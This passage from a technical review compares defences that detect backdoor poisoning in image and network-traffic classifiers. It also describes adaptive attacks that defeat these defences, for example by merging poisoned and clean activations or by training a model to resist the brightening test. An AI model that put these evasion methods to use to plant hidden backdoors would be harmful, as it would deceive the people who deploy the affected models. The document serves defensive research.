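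SPECTRE requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and it filters only the class with the highest average score. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments, this was the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. Defending against an attacker with several target classes would require a different procedure.

### The four methods on the same poison

Qi and colleagues tested all four methods on the same six attacks, with 150 poisoned images each. Five of the attacks are described above. The sixth, Dynamic, is an earlier attack by Nguyen and Tran whose trigger changes from image to image. The table gives the silhouette score for the true division between poisoned and clean activations, and the share of the poisoned images that each method removed.

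| Attack | Silhouette | Activation clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |

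SCAn removed all of the TaCT poison, as Tang and colleagues designed it to, but none of the Blended poison. Only SPECTRE worked against all six attacks.

Removing most of the poison is often not enough to prevent the backdoor. Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of the TaCT poison, but the retrained model's ASR was almost unchanged at 96.4%, because the roughly 56 poisoned images that remained were enough to implant the backdoor again. Removing a similar share of the ISSBA poison lowered the ASR to 1.1%, presumably because ISSBA's trigger is harder to learn from so few examples.

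SPECTRE is not always the best choice either. On German traffic signs, it removed none of the Blended poison, while activation clustering removed 84.8%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the Blended poison and activation clustering removed none. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports similar variation for backdoors planted during distillation, which condenses a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE detected the poison well on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of photographs, even though the researchers specified which class to check. A defender can't assume that a method that works on one dataset will work on another.

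### Attacks that make the groups merge

In every attack in the table, the poisoned examples formed a distinguishable group. Qi and colleagues asked whether this was inevitable and considered two explanations for why it usually happens. One is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so the network learns an extremely strong signal for it, which only poisoned images produce. The other is that recognising a trigger has little to do with recognising birds or trucks, so the network learns two unrelated tasks and need not represent their examples alike.

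They then designed two adaptive attacks, one based on Blended and one on small patches, that undermine both explanations. The attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, so the network can't fit the training data using the trigger alone. It must also use the image's ordinary features, which makes the activations of poisoned and clean images more alike.

Activation clustering removed none of the poison in either attack. After filtering and retraining, the ASR was 76% for the blended version and 97.5% for the patch version, essentially the same as without a defence. The silhouette scores were 0.11 and 0.09, far lower than for the ordinary attacks. SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the poison in the blended version and none in the patch version. Clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the accuracy of a network trained without poison, so a routine accuracy test would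 not have raised suspicion.

Activation clustering also removed none of this poison on traffic signs, on Imagenette or with two other network architectures. Chen and colleagues were therefore wrong to judge in 2018 that an attacker who could only tamper with the data had no obvious way around the method.

An earlier paper, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), describes a clean-label attack that placed 100 poisoned images in the target class. Spectral Signatures was given the target class and could flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes, and at best it found almost half. The researchers put this down to the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images.

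### What merging costs the attacker

Hiding a backdoor from these defences can make it less reliable. The ordinary Blended attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, while the adaptive version had an ASR of 76.5% before any filtering. When Qi and colleagues weakened the link between trigger and label further, SPECTRE detected no poisoned samples, but the ASR fell as low as 56.5%. The patch version of the adaptive attack had an ASR of 97.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 63.1% on traffic signs.

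The attacker also has to avoid using too few or too many poisoned images. With 50 instead of 150, the blended version's ASR was only 18.1%. With 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger was so common that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway. Qi and colleagues count only images with the false target label as poisoned, but the main attacks altered 300 and 450 images in total.

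When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between the poisoned and clean groups, the groups still differed, although much less than in ordinary attacks. A real defender doesn't have this knowledge. It is an open question whether a better method could find the remaining difference without it, or whether an attacker who can only alter data could remove that difference altogether.

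Some other defences also did better against these attacks on different architectures and datasets. With a VGG-16 network, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poisoned images in both attacks. On traffic signs, it removed 74.4% of the patch version's poisoned images, but also a quarter of the clean images. Defences that do not depend on separate activations may be unaffected. For example, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, reduced the patch version's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 2.2%.

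### An attacker who runs the training

An attacker who trains the model can directly make poisoned and clean activations overlap. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) trained the network both to classify correctly and to make the activations of poisoned and clean inputs indistinguishable. An attacker who can only change the data cannot add this second objective, because whoever runs the training chooses what the network optimises.

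Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of the whole training set, which came to 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on traffic signs. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect division and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well k-means separated poisoned examples from clean ones. For ordinary backdoored models, the index was between 0.979 and 0.998, and filtering followed by retraining lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.9% or less. For models trained to hide the backdoor, the index was between 0.0006 and 0.642, and the ASR after filtering was between 74.3% and 96.2%. These results assume that the defender picks the right cluster to remove, which favours the defence.

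These figures are about as bad for activation clustering as those of Qi and colleagues, but they matter less in practice because the method is meant for defenders who train the model themselves. Even a customer who receives both a model and its training data from a suspicious supplier can simply train a new network on the data and cluster that network's activations instead. The new network would be like Tan and Shokri's ordinary backdoored models, in which k-means separated the poisoned activations from the clean ones almost perfectly. The attack is a serious problem only for a defender who relies on the supplier's model to judge the data.

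### False alarms, and triggers without poison

Activation clustering can also flag a group of images that contains no poison. In each of Qi and colleagues' four tests on Imagenette, it removed 2.4% to 3.2% of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones. Natural subgroups small enough to fall under the 35% limit are a likely cause. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Qi and colleagues' version removed nothing, but Tamang's similar version raised false alarms in two of five runs.

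Conversely, a model can have a working trigger even if its training data contain no poison. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models downloaded from the internet that, as far as they knew, nobody had attacked. They found 315 triggers that worked like those of planted backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

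A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed another model's rating of 90% of the test reviews. An attacker with access to such a model and a few sample inputs can search for these triggers without altering the training data. Tao and colleagues attribute the triggers mainly to the composition of the datasets.

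Activation clustering has no poisoned examples to find in these cases, because no one planted any. A result of "no poison" may be correct for the data but provide little evidence about whether someone can exploit the model. Tao and colleagues could remove the vulnerabilities they studied by retraining the models to resist such triggers, which reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

### Newer versions for code and network traffic

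Researchers are still adapting these methods to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines Spectral Signatures for models that process code. Every attack it tested had an ASR of 100%, even at a poison rate of 1%, so a defence for such models has to work when very little of the data is poisoned.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, adapted activation clustering to tables of network traffic. Their model classifies each connection as harmless or malicious from 121 features. They do not cluster the activations themselves, but the contribution of each feature to the prediction. In a network built from simple on-off units (ReLUs), the score for any single input is a weighted sum of its features, so the contribution of feature j is

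φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the feature's value and βⱼ its weight for that input. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and does not need to know in advance how many there are. The defender then compares each cluster with the largest one to see which features differ most. This can reveal the trigger itself, which the original method leaves a person to find by looking through the examples.

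Høyheim and colleagues planted a trigger in 1% of the records by setting one packet field, the time-to-live, to an unusual value. Of the 3,236 triggered records they analysed, 3,233 fell into a separate cluster, and the time-to-live stood out as the feature responsible. When they spread the trigger over two fields, the groups were less distinct, and 12% of the triggered records fell into the main cluster.

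They then removed the backdoor by deleting the connections it used, without retraining the model. In the one-field test, the model's accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, about the same as on malicious traffic without the trigger.

These results are promising, but they come from one simulated dataset with a fixed trigger. The researchers did not compare their method with other defences or test it against an adaptive attack. The test was easier than the 1% rate suggests, because they analysed only records that the model had classified as harmless. About 8% of those carried the trigger, well above the 3% at which activation clustering failed on CIFAR-10. The method also cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a natural correlation between features, so someone who knows the network has to decide whether an odd time-to-live value is an attack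 or a quirk of the data.

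## How SCALE-UP tests an input by brightening it

Clustering needs the model's activations, which a customer who can only query the model never sees. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo and colleagues instead brighten an input by multiplying every pixel value by the same number, then check whether the predicted label changes.

### What brightening does to a backdoored model's predictions

The idea came from earlier work on physical triggers, which suggested that brightening a trigger does not weaken the backdoor and can even strengthen it. A defender does not know whether an image contains a trigger or where it is, so Guo and colleagues tried brightening the whole image.

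Guo and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34, a common image classifier, to compare a clean model with two backdoored ones, one poisoned with BadNets and one with ISSBA. Both backdoors had an ASR of at least 99%. They multiplied the pixel values by increasingly large numbers and recorded the probability each model gave to the label it had predicted before scaling. In the clean model, this probability fell for clean and triggered images alike. In the backdoored models, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones. They call this scaled prediction consistency.

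Triggered images keep their labels when brightened only if the model has learned the trigger. The trigger's appearance alone can't explain this, because the images would then have kept their labels in the clean model too.

It is less clear why it appears. In their conference slides, Guo and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and without a measurement, that networks respond to a trigger more linearly than to ordinary features. If so, a trigger that is five times brighter gives roughly five times as much evidence for the target class, while the shapes and shades that identify a bird become distorted. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of a BadNets model's last hidden layer and found that brightening shifted them more for clean images than for triggered ones, which fits the suggestion but does not prove it.

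### From one image to a score

Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and C(x) the label that the model gives it. The defender chooses a set S of multipliers, for which the paper's example is {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}. For each n in the set, the defender multiplies every pixel value by n, cuts anything above 1 back to 1, and sends the result to the model. The image's scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is then

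SPC(x) = (number of n in S with C(n·x) = C(x)) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of multipliers. The defender flags the image if its SPC is above a threshold T.

Suppose a defender tests two photographs of birds, one of which carries a trigger with "truck" as its target class. The model might return these labels:

| Copy | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | bird | truck |
| × 3 | bird | truck |
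| × 5 | aeroplane | truck |
| × 7 | aeroplane | truck |
| × 9 | ship | truck |
| × 11 | ship | ship |
| SPC | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With T = 0.5, the defender accepts the first image and flags the second. The defender doesn't need to know that both images show birds, because the score compares the model's labels only with one another.

Five copies give only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a small change in the threshold T can have a large effect or none. Any T from 0.4 to just below 0.6 gives the same verdicts. At T = 0.8, the defender would flag only images whose copies all keep their label, and would miss the triggered bird. More copies give a finer scale. On Tiny ImageNet, detection improved as Guo and colleagues added multipliers, and in most settings it was best with eleven or more.

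### What clipping does to the picture

Cutting values back to 1, or clipping, is necessary because an ordinary image cannot contain anything brighter than full brightness. It also means that the larger multipliers do much more than brighten the picture. This is what happens to six pixel values:

| Original value | × 3 | × 5 | × 7 | × 9 | × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
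| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A value reaches the limit if it was at least 1/n in the original image. For n = 3 that is about 0.33, and for n = 11 it is about 0.09, or 24 on a scale from 0 to 255. A dark grey of 0.2 and a mid-grey of 0.4 are easy to tell apart in the original, but from n = 5 onwards both are white. The last copies of a daylight photograph are therefore mostly white, with detail only in places that were nearly black.

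Clipping acts on red, green and blue separately, so it changes colours too. At n = 11, a dark red pixel (0.30, 0.02, 0.02) becomes bright red (1, 0.22, 0.22), and a beige pixel (0.8, 0.7, 0.5) becomes white.

This loss of shading and texture probably explains much of why the predicted labels of clean images change. Brightening leaves some triggers unchanged. Hou and colleagues' version of BadNets uses a small black-and-white grid. Its black pixels stay at 0 and its white pixels stay at 1, so the grid is the same in every copy while the picture around it washes out.

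The same arithmetic can also mislead the defender. Hou and colleagues point out that a clean image made up of black and white pixels hardly changes when brightened, and that a white trigger can vanish when its surroundings turn white. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) found clean images that kept their labels because a dark object remained visible however bright the picture became.

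### Adjusting for differences between classes

Clean images of some classes keep their labels under brightening much more often than others. A single threshold then causes many false alarms in the stable classes. If the defender has some clean images of each class, a second version of SCALE-UP tries to correct for this. The defender computes the SPC of the clean images and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each class. When a suspicious image arrives, the defender adjusts its SPC using the figures for the class that the model predicts, written ŷ. The paper prints the adjustment as

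NSPC(x) = SPC(x) − μ_ŷ / σ_ŷ

The printed formula divides only the mean by σ_ŷ, whereas the usual standard score, (SPC(x) − μ_ŷ) / σ_ŷ, measures how many standard deviations the image lies above the average for its class. The two formulas can rank images differently by how suspicious they are.

Suppose clean images of class A have a mean SPC of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while those of class B have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An SPC of 0.8 has a standard score of 6 in class A, which is very unusual, but only 0.5 in class B, which is ordinary. The printed formula gives −1.2 for class A and −0.7 for class B, so the class B image looks more suspicious.

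Guo and colleagues say they automatically balance the two terms to bring them to the same level, but do not explain how. Multiplying μ/σ by one constant for all classes would not fix the ordering in this example. The formula for σ also seems to contain an error, since it subtracts the mean SPC from the image itself instead of from the image's SPC. A missing pair of brackets would explain the main discrepancy, but anyone who implements this version should check the printed formula against the code that Guo and colleagues released. The method is also available in BackdoorBox, an open-source toolbox for backdoor research.

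Guo and colleagues used 100 clean images per class, the number at which performance levelled off on Tiny ImageNet. That is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 but 20,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Having to supply 20,000 images is a lot for a customer without access to the training data.

The adjustment also often fails on clean images of the target class. When a backdoor works, the model assigns the triggered image to the target class, so the defender adjusts it by the same amount as a clean image of that class. If those clean images also keep their labels when brightened, the adjustment can't separate the two groups. Hou and colleagues tested the adjusted version against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and it wrongly flagged 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class, compared with 19% to 29% of those from other classes.

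### A theorem about triggered images

Guo and colleagues support their observation with a theorem. Let N_p be the number of poisoned training examples, N_b the number of clean ones, x′ a triggered image and y_t the target class. The theorem states that as N_p approaches N_b,

C(n·x′) → y_t for every n ≥ 1

In other words, a model trained on enough poison gives the target label to a triggered image however much the defender brightens it.

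To prove this, Guo and colleagues replace the neural network with kernel regression, a simpler method in which every training example votes for its own label. Examples that are closer to the input have more weight. For an input z and a training example xᵢ, the weight is

K(z, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ‖z − xᵢ‖²)

where the positive number γ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Let P be the total weight of the poisoned examples and B that of the clean ones. All poisoned examples vote for the target class, so its predicted probability is at least P / (P + B). The target class is certain to win if P is greater than B.

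With equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the proof can pair each clean image with a triggered version of itself. The two versions differ only where the trigger is. Take one pixel there, and let t be its value in the trigger and v its value in the clean image. In the brightened input, this pixel has the value nt. The squared distance from the input to the clean version exceeds that to the triggered version by

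(nt − v)² − (nt − t)² = (t − v)² + 2(n − 1)t(t − v)

The first term on the right is never negative. Guo and colleagues assume that the second term averages to about zero over the trigger's pixels and the training images. The triggered versions are then closer to the input, so P is greater than B and the label stays the same.

That assumption matters because the second term is negative wherever the trigger is darker than the image it covers, unless the trigger is completely black, and its magnitude grows with n. With t = 0.3, v = 0.6 and n = 5, the first term is 0.09 and the second is −0.72, so the clean version is closer. The proof therefore does not cover a grey trigger on mostly brighter images.

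The theorem also assumes equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, which is a poison rate of 50%, while Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the set in their experiments. At 10%, there are nine clean examples for every poisoned one, so the proof's pairwise comparison no longer works. The conclusion might still hold, because the target class only has to beat the strongest other class, not all the clean examples together, but the proof does not show this. It also leaves out clipping, so its pixel values can rise far above 1.

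Most importantly, the theorem covers only triggered images. SCALE-UP also needs the model's predicted labels for clean images to change as the images are brightened, and the evidence for that is entirely experimental.

Those experiments suggest that the effect holds well outside the theorem's conditions. Guo and colleagues lowered the poison rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%, which left the ASR below 70%. The AUROC was still above 0.95 for triggered images that fooled the model, and above 0.8 for all triggered images, including those that the model classified correctly.

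### How well it detected six attacks

In the main experiments, Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They used six attacks, all with an ASR above 97%. BadNets, the label-consistent attack, WaNet and ISSBA are described above. PhysicalBA uses a patch whose position and appearance may differ between training and use. TUAP is a clean-label attack that spreads a faint pattern, calculated to mislead a network, over the whole image. To make the test less dependent on one fixed set of images, they added copies of the clean and triggered test images with a little random noise applied.

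They compared SCALE-UP with several other detectors, including STRIP, which lays other images over the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. STRIP needs the probability of every class, so it has more information than SCALE-UP, which uses only predicted labels. The table gives the AUROC for each attack. "Adjusted" is the version of SCALE-UP that uses clean images to correct for class differences.

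| Attack | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: SCALE-UP | CIFAR-10: adjusted | Tiny ImageNet: STRIP | Tiny ImageNet: SCALE-UP | Tiny ImageNet: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.638 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
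| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.501 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.745 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

SCALE-UP's higher average comes from the three attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. Against WaNet and ISSBA, STRIP was no better than guessing, while SCALE-UP had an AUROC above 0.9. Against the three attacks that use patches, the two methods did about equally well on CIFAR-10, and STRIP was slightly better on Tiny ImageNet.

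SCALE-UP's weakest results were against TUAP. ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks the image and pads its edges, did better against that attack, scoring 0.869 on CIFAR-10 and 0.866 on Tiny ImageNet. But it too failed against WaNet and ISSBA.

The clean images raised the average by only 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on Tiny ImageNet. Even that small gain is hard to interpret, because Guo and colleagues trained the models somewhat differently for the tests of the adjusted version, adding a smaller amount of poison for labels other than the target class. A customer without clean data seems to lose very little by using the simpler version.

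SCALE-UP also did well against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.971, the same as for ordinary BadNets, while STRIP's was 0.617. In another test, Guo and colleagues planted backdoors for several target classes in one CIFAR-10 model. Detection got slightly worse as they added target classes, but the AUROC was still at least 0.883 when every class was a target.

These results depend partly on the network. After a reviewer objected that all the original experiments used ResNet, the researchers' *Rebuttal* added a test on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-19, an older design. The average AUROC was 0.868 without clean data and 0.887 with it. The AUROC for ISSBA fell from 0.948 with ResNet-34 to 0.767 with VGG-19, though the class adjustment raised it to 0.836. TUAP became easier to detect, with its AUROC rising from 0.763 to 0.858.

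### Choosing a threshold

A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still raise many false alarms. Another reviewer wrote that losing even about 2% of a self-driving car's camera frames to false alarms would be unacceptable. In the *Rebuttal*, the researchers answered that users can choose the threshold to suit their needs, accepting more missed triggers to get fewer false alarms. They also suggested using the method offline to look for poisoned data in a training set, where a false alarm does less harm.

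Neither version comes with a rule for setting the threshold. Pal and colleagues applied SPC with a threshold of 0.5 to CIFAR-10 training images and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones.

### Why noise does not work as well

SCALE-UP might work simply because triggered images keep their labels under any disturbance, not just brightening. To test this, Guo and colleagues replaced the brightened copies with copies containing increasing amounts of random noise and left the rest of the method unchanged.

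Noise worked well for attacks that use a visible patch. On CIFAR-10, without clean data, the AUROC was 0.939 for BadNets and 0.976 for PhysicalBA, the latter slightly higher than with brightening. But it was only 0.698 for TUAP, 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. The average fell from 0.928 with brightening to 0.724 with noise, which is below STRIP's. On Tiny ImageNet, noise also failed against WaNet and ISSBA.

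Guo and colleagues suspect that faint triggers spread over the whole image are less robust to noise, but they have no theoretical explanation. One plausible reason is that random noise covers up a faint pattern, while multiplying the pixel values strengthens the pattern along with the rest of the image, at least until values are clipped. Multiplication also leaves every pixel in its place, so it does not undo the warping that WaNet uses as its trigger.

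### What the extra queries cost

Guo and colleagues measured SCALE-UP as only about 5% slower than ordinary prediction, even though it needs six predictions per image when it uses five multipliers. According to the *Rebuttal*, they sent all the copies through the model together in one batch, which a graphics processor handles in nearly the same time as a single image. They timed the competing detectors the same way, as Hou and colleagues did in their later comparison.

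The 5% figure refers to time, and computation still grows with the number of copies. If a service accepts only one image at a time, the defender can send the copies in parallel, which the researchers say takes about as long but needs more memory. A customer who pays per prediction would pay six times as much for each image.

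## When brightening does not reveal the trigger

SCALE-UP works only if a triggered image keeps its label when the defender brightens it and a clean image does not. According to Guo and colleagues, the first condition likely fails because the model learned the trigger too weakly, and the second because the dataset is so simple that clean images also keep their labels.

### When the model has barely learned the trigger

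If a model has fitted its poisoned examples closely, the trigger determines the prediction even after brightening. A weakly learned trigger may only just change the prediction on the original image and fail to change it on the brightened copies. On other images it fails even before brightening, so the model gives them their true labels and they behave like clean images. Guo and colleagues therefore warn that detection may get sharply worse when the attack success rate (ASR) is low.

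Their BadNets test with only 0.4% of the whole training set poisoned went better than the warning suggests. The AUROC was above 0.95 for triggered images that fooled the model, and still above 0.8 when they included those that did not. The failed triggers alone could explain the gap. If 70% of triggered images succeed and have an AUROC of 0.95, while the other 30% look just like clean images, the overall AUROC is

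0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82

Missing that 30% does the defender little harm, because the attack failed on those images anyway.

However, BadNets uses a fixed patch, which a network can learn from very few examples. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test with WaNet, the attack that warps the image. With 1% of the whole set poisoned, the ASR was 28.6%. SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, even though they counted only the triggered images that fooled the model.

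A low ASR only partly explains why SCALE-UP detects WaNet poorly. With 2% of the whole set poisoned, WaNet's ASR was 96.8%, but SCALE-UP's AUROC was only 0.746. With 10% poisoned, the ASR was 99.7% and the AUROC fell to 0.672. For BadNets, the AUROC stayed between 0.959 and 0.971 over the same range, so the kind of trigger mattered much more than the amount of poison.

### When clean images keep their labels

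Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. They suspect that when the data are simple and lack variety, the network overfits the clean images too. Clean images then keep their predicted labels when brightened as consistently as triggered ones do.

The explanation is even simpler for MNIST, because black-and-white images hardly change under brightening. Even at eleven times the brightness, only the grey edges of the digits turn white, which makes the strokes a little thicker but leaves the digits recognisable.

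Ordinary photographs can also keep their label when brightened, which gives the defender a false alarm. Pal and colleagues found a picture of a cat that kept its label after the cat itself had disappeared into white. A yellow patch was still visible, and when they pasted it onto a black image, the network predicted "cat". The patch did not have this effect on another photograph, so it was too weak to work as a general trigger, but it was enough to make a clean image look suspicious. Some pictures turn almost completely white, but the network still has to give them a label, which may happen to be the original one.

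### When clipping erases the trigger

Hou and colleagues retested SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, using the version that adjusts for class differences. The table compares their AUROC results with the original figures for that version, where both exist.

| Attack | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.943 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 |
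| WaNet | 0.925 | 0.672 |
| Blended | not tested | 0.644 |
| Narcissus | not tested | 0.673 |
| TaCT | not tested | 0.614 |

Four of the five original results replicated almost exactly. The exception is WaNet. Hou and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker also modifies the training, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Pal and colleagues measured 0.726 for the simpler form of SCALE-UP against a version that only alters the data. The result for TaCT is also surprising, since SCALE-UP scored 0.971 against a different source-specific attack in the original paper.

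Hou and colleagues give an average of 0.731 for their seven main attacks on CIFAR-10, but the seven individual figures average 0.87, so the overall result is better than the one they report.

The problem is clearest with Blended, whose trigger is a faint pattern visible only as small differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Clipping erases these differences once both pixels reach the limit. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the pattern had practically vanished at seven times the original brightness. At the threshold of 0.5, SPC flagged only 12.7% of the Blended poison but wrongly flagged about 18% of clean CIFAR-10 training images. Discarding the flagged images would therefore have increased the poisoned share of the data.

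The attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to defeat activation clustering had mixed results against SCALE-UP. In Hou and colleagues' test, SCALE-UP detected the patch version with an AUROC of 0.941, although clustering had found none of its poison. Against the blended version, Pal and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.331 for plain SPC. SCALE-UP may therefore detect an attack that evades clustering, but only if the trigger still works after brightening.

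### Attackers who prepare for the test

Guo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains the model not to give triggered images the target label when they are brightened. Against this attack, SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. The attacker has to control the training to do this, as the supplier of a third-party model does.

They reply that the attack makes the trigger fragile. Adding a small amount of random noise to the input greatly reduced the adaptive attack's success rate but hardly affected the ordinary attack's. They suspect the extra training goal stops the network from generalising well from its poisoned examples.

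This shows that evading SCALE-UP had a real drawback for the attacker in this case. SCALE-UP itself is still not robust, because the customer would have to add the noise as a second defence. Guo and colleagues tested the noise defence only with BadNets on CIFAR-10, and not against an attacker who expected both defences.

Other attacks evade brightening without this kind of training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces an attack that SCALE-UP could not detect, although SCALE-UP caught the three older attacks in the same comparison. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into the structure of a finished model and found similar SPC values for images with and without the trigger. They compared only 20 images. Their attack is also not data poisoning, since the model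 never learns the trigger from examples, so SCALE-UP's explanation for why triggered images keep their labels doesn't apply. The result still matters to a customer who can't inspect the model, because a supplier could use either kind of backdoor.

### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model instead of the image

Hou and colleagues trace SCALE-UP's weakness to the upper limit on pixel values. A prediction depends on both the image and the model's parameters, and the parameters have no such limit. Their method, IBD-PSC, therefore amplifies some of the model's parameters instead of the image's pixel values.

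The part in question is batch normalisation, a step that many image classifiers repeat throughout the network to keep activations in a convenient range. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each such layer turns an activation a into

b = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. The defender multiplies γ and β by 1.5, first in the last such layer, then in the last two, and so on. The search stops when the altered model gets more than 60% of a small set of clean images wrong. If that takes k layers, the defender makes five altered models, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.

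For a suspicious image x, let pⱼ(x) be the probability that the model with j amplified layers gives to the label predicted by the original model. The score is the average over the five models:

PSC(x) = (p_k(x) + p_(k+1)(x) + … + p_(k+4)(x)) / 5

The defender flags the image if the score is above 0.9. The predicted labels of clean images should change as the model becomes distorted, while those of triggered images should stay the same.

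Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem. It assumes that the activations of each class form a bell-shaped group, and that the target class of a backdoored model has the widest one because it includes triggered images of every kind. Amplification pushes activations far from the centre, where the widest group is the most likely match. The model then assigns almost every image to the target class, which changes the labels of clean images from other classes but not those of triggered images.

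By the same reasoning, clean images of the target class should keep their label and cause false alarms, but the model relabelled many of them as a class that is hard to recognise, such as "cat". Hou and colleagues did not expect this and cannot yet explain it. IBD-PSC wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean target-class images for five of eight attacks, and 17% to 18% for Blended and ISSBA. For WaNet, it wrongly flagged 69.2% of them and 8.2% of clean images from other classes. At those rates, it would flag about one clean image in seven if there were ten equally common classes.

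Despite this weakness, the AUROC was at least 0.939 against each of thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10, including 0.998 for Blended and 0.986 for TaCT. On models without a backdoor, the false-alarm rate was 2% to 3% for CIFAR-10, below 0.4% for a 200-class subset of ImageNet and about 6% for GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on GTSRB to overfitting, as Guo and colleagues did for SCALE-UP, so amplifying the model instead of the image doesn't entirely remove that problem.

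IBD-PSC also held up better against attackers who know how it works. When Hou and colleagues trained backdoored models to classify clean images correctly under amplification, its AUROC never fell below 0.819. In the example they examined, the search for k went further back, from 10 layers to 15, and reached layers that the attacker had not prepared. They also trained models to be less confident about triggered images under amplification, but this often ruined accuracy on clean images, which would give the attack away.

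*TED++* (2025) ranks IBD-PSC among the most effective defences of its kind, but the attack introduced in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* evaded both IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP.

To get this better detection, the defender needs the model's weights and about 100 clean images, so a customer who sees only predicted labels can't use the method. The method also depends on batch normalisation, which most transformers, the networks behind language models, do not use. Running the five altered models takes more memory if they run side by side, or more time if they run one after another.

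### A search through the training data

Pal and colleagues adapted scaled prediction consistency (SPC) to find poisoned images in a training set, the same task that activation clustering addresses. The defender has the data and can train a model on them, but has no trusted clean images and no basis for choosing a threshold. They note that plain SPC not only needs a threshold but can also fail because clipping can erase a trigger and a clean object can stay recognisable at any brightness.

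Their solution is to brighten only the part of the picture that contains the trigger. The defender doesn't know where that is, so the method has to find a mask m, which gives every pixel position a weight between 0 and 1. It also subtracts a small amount τ from the pixel values before brightening, so that fewer of them reach the limit. The altered image is

x̃ = (x − τ) ⊙ m

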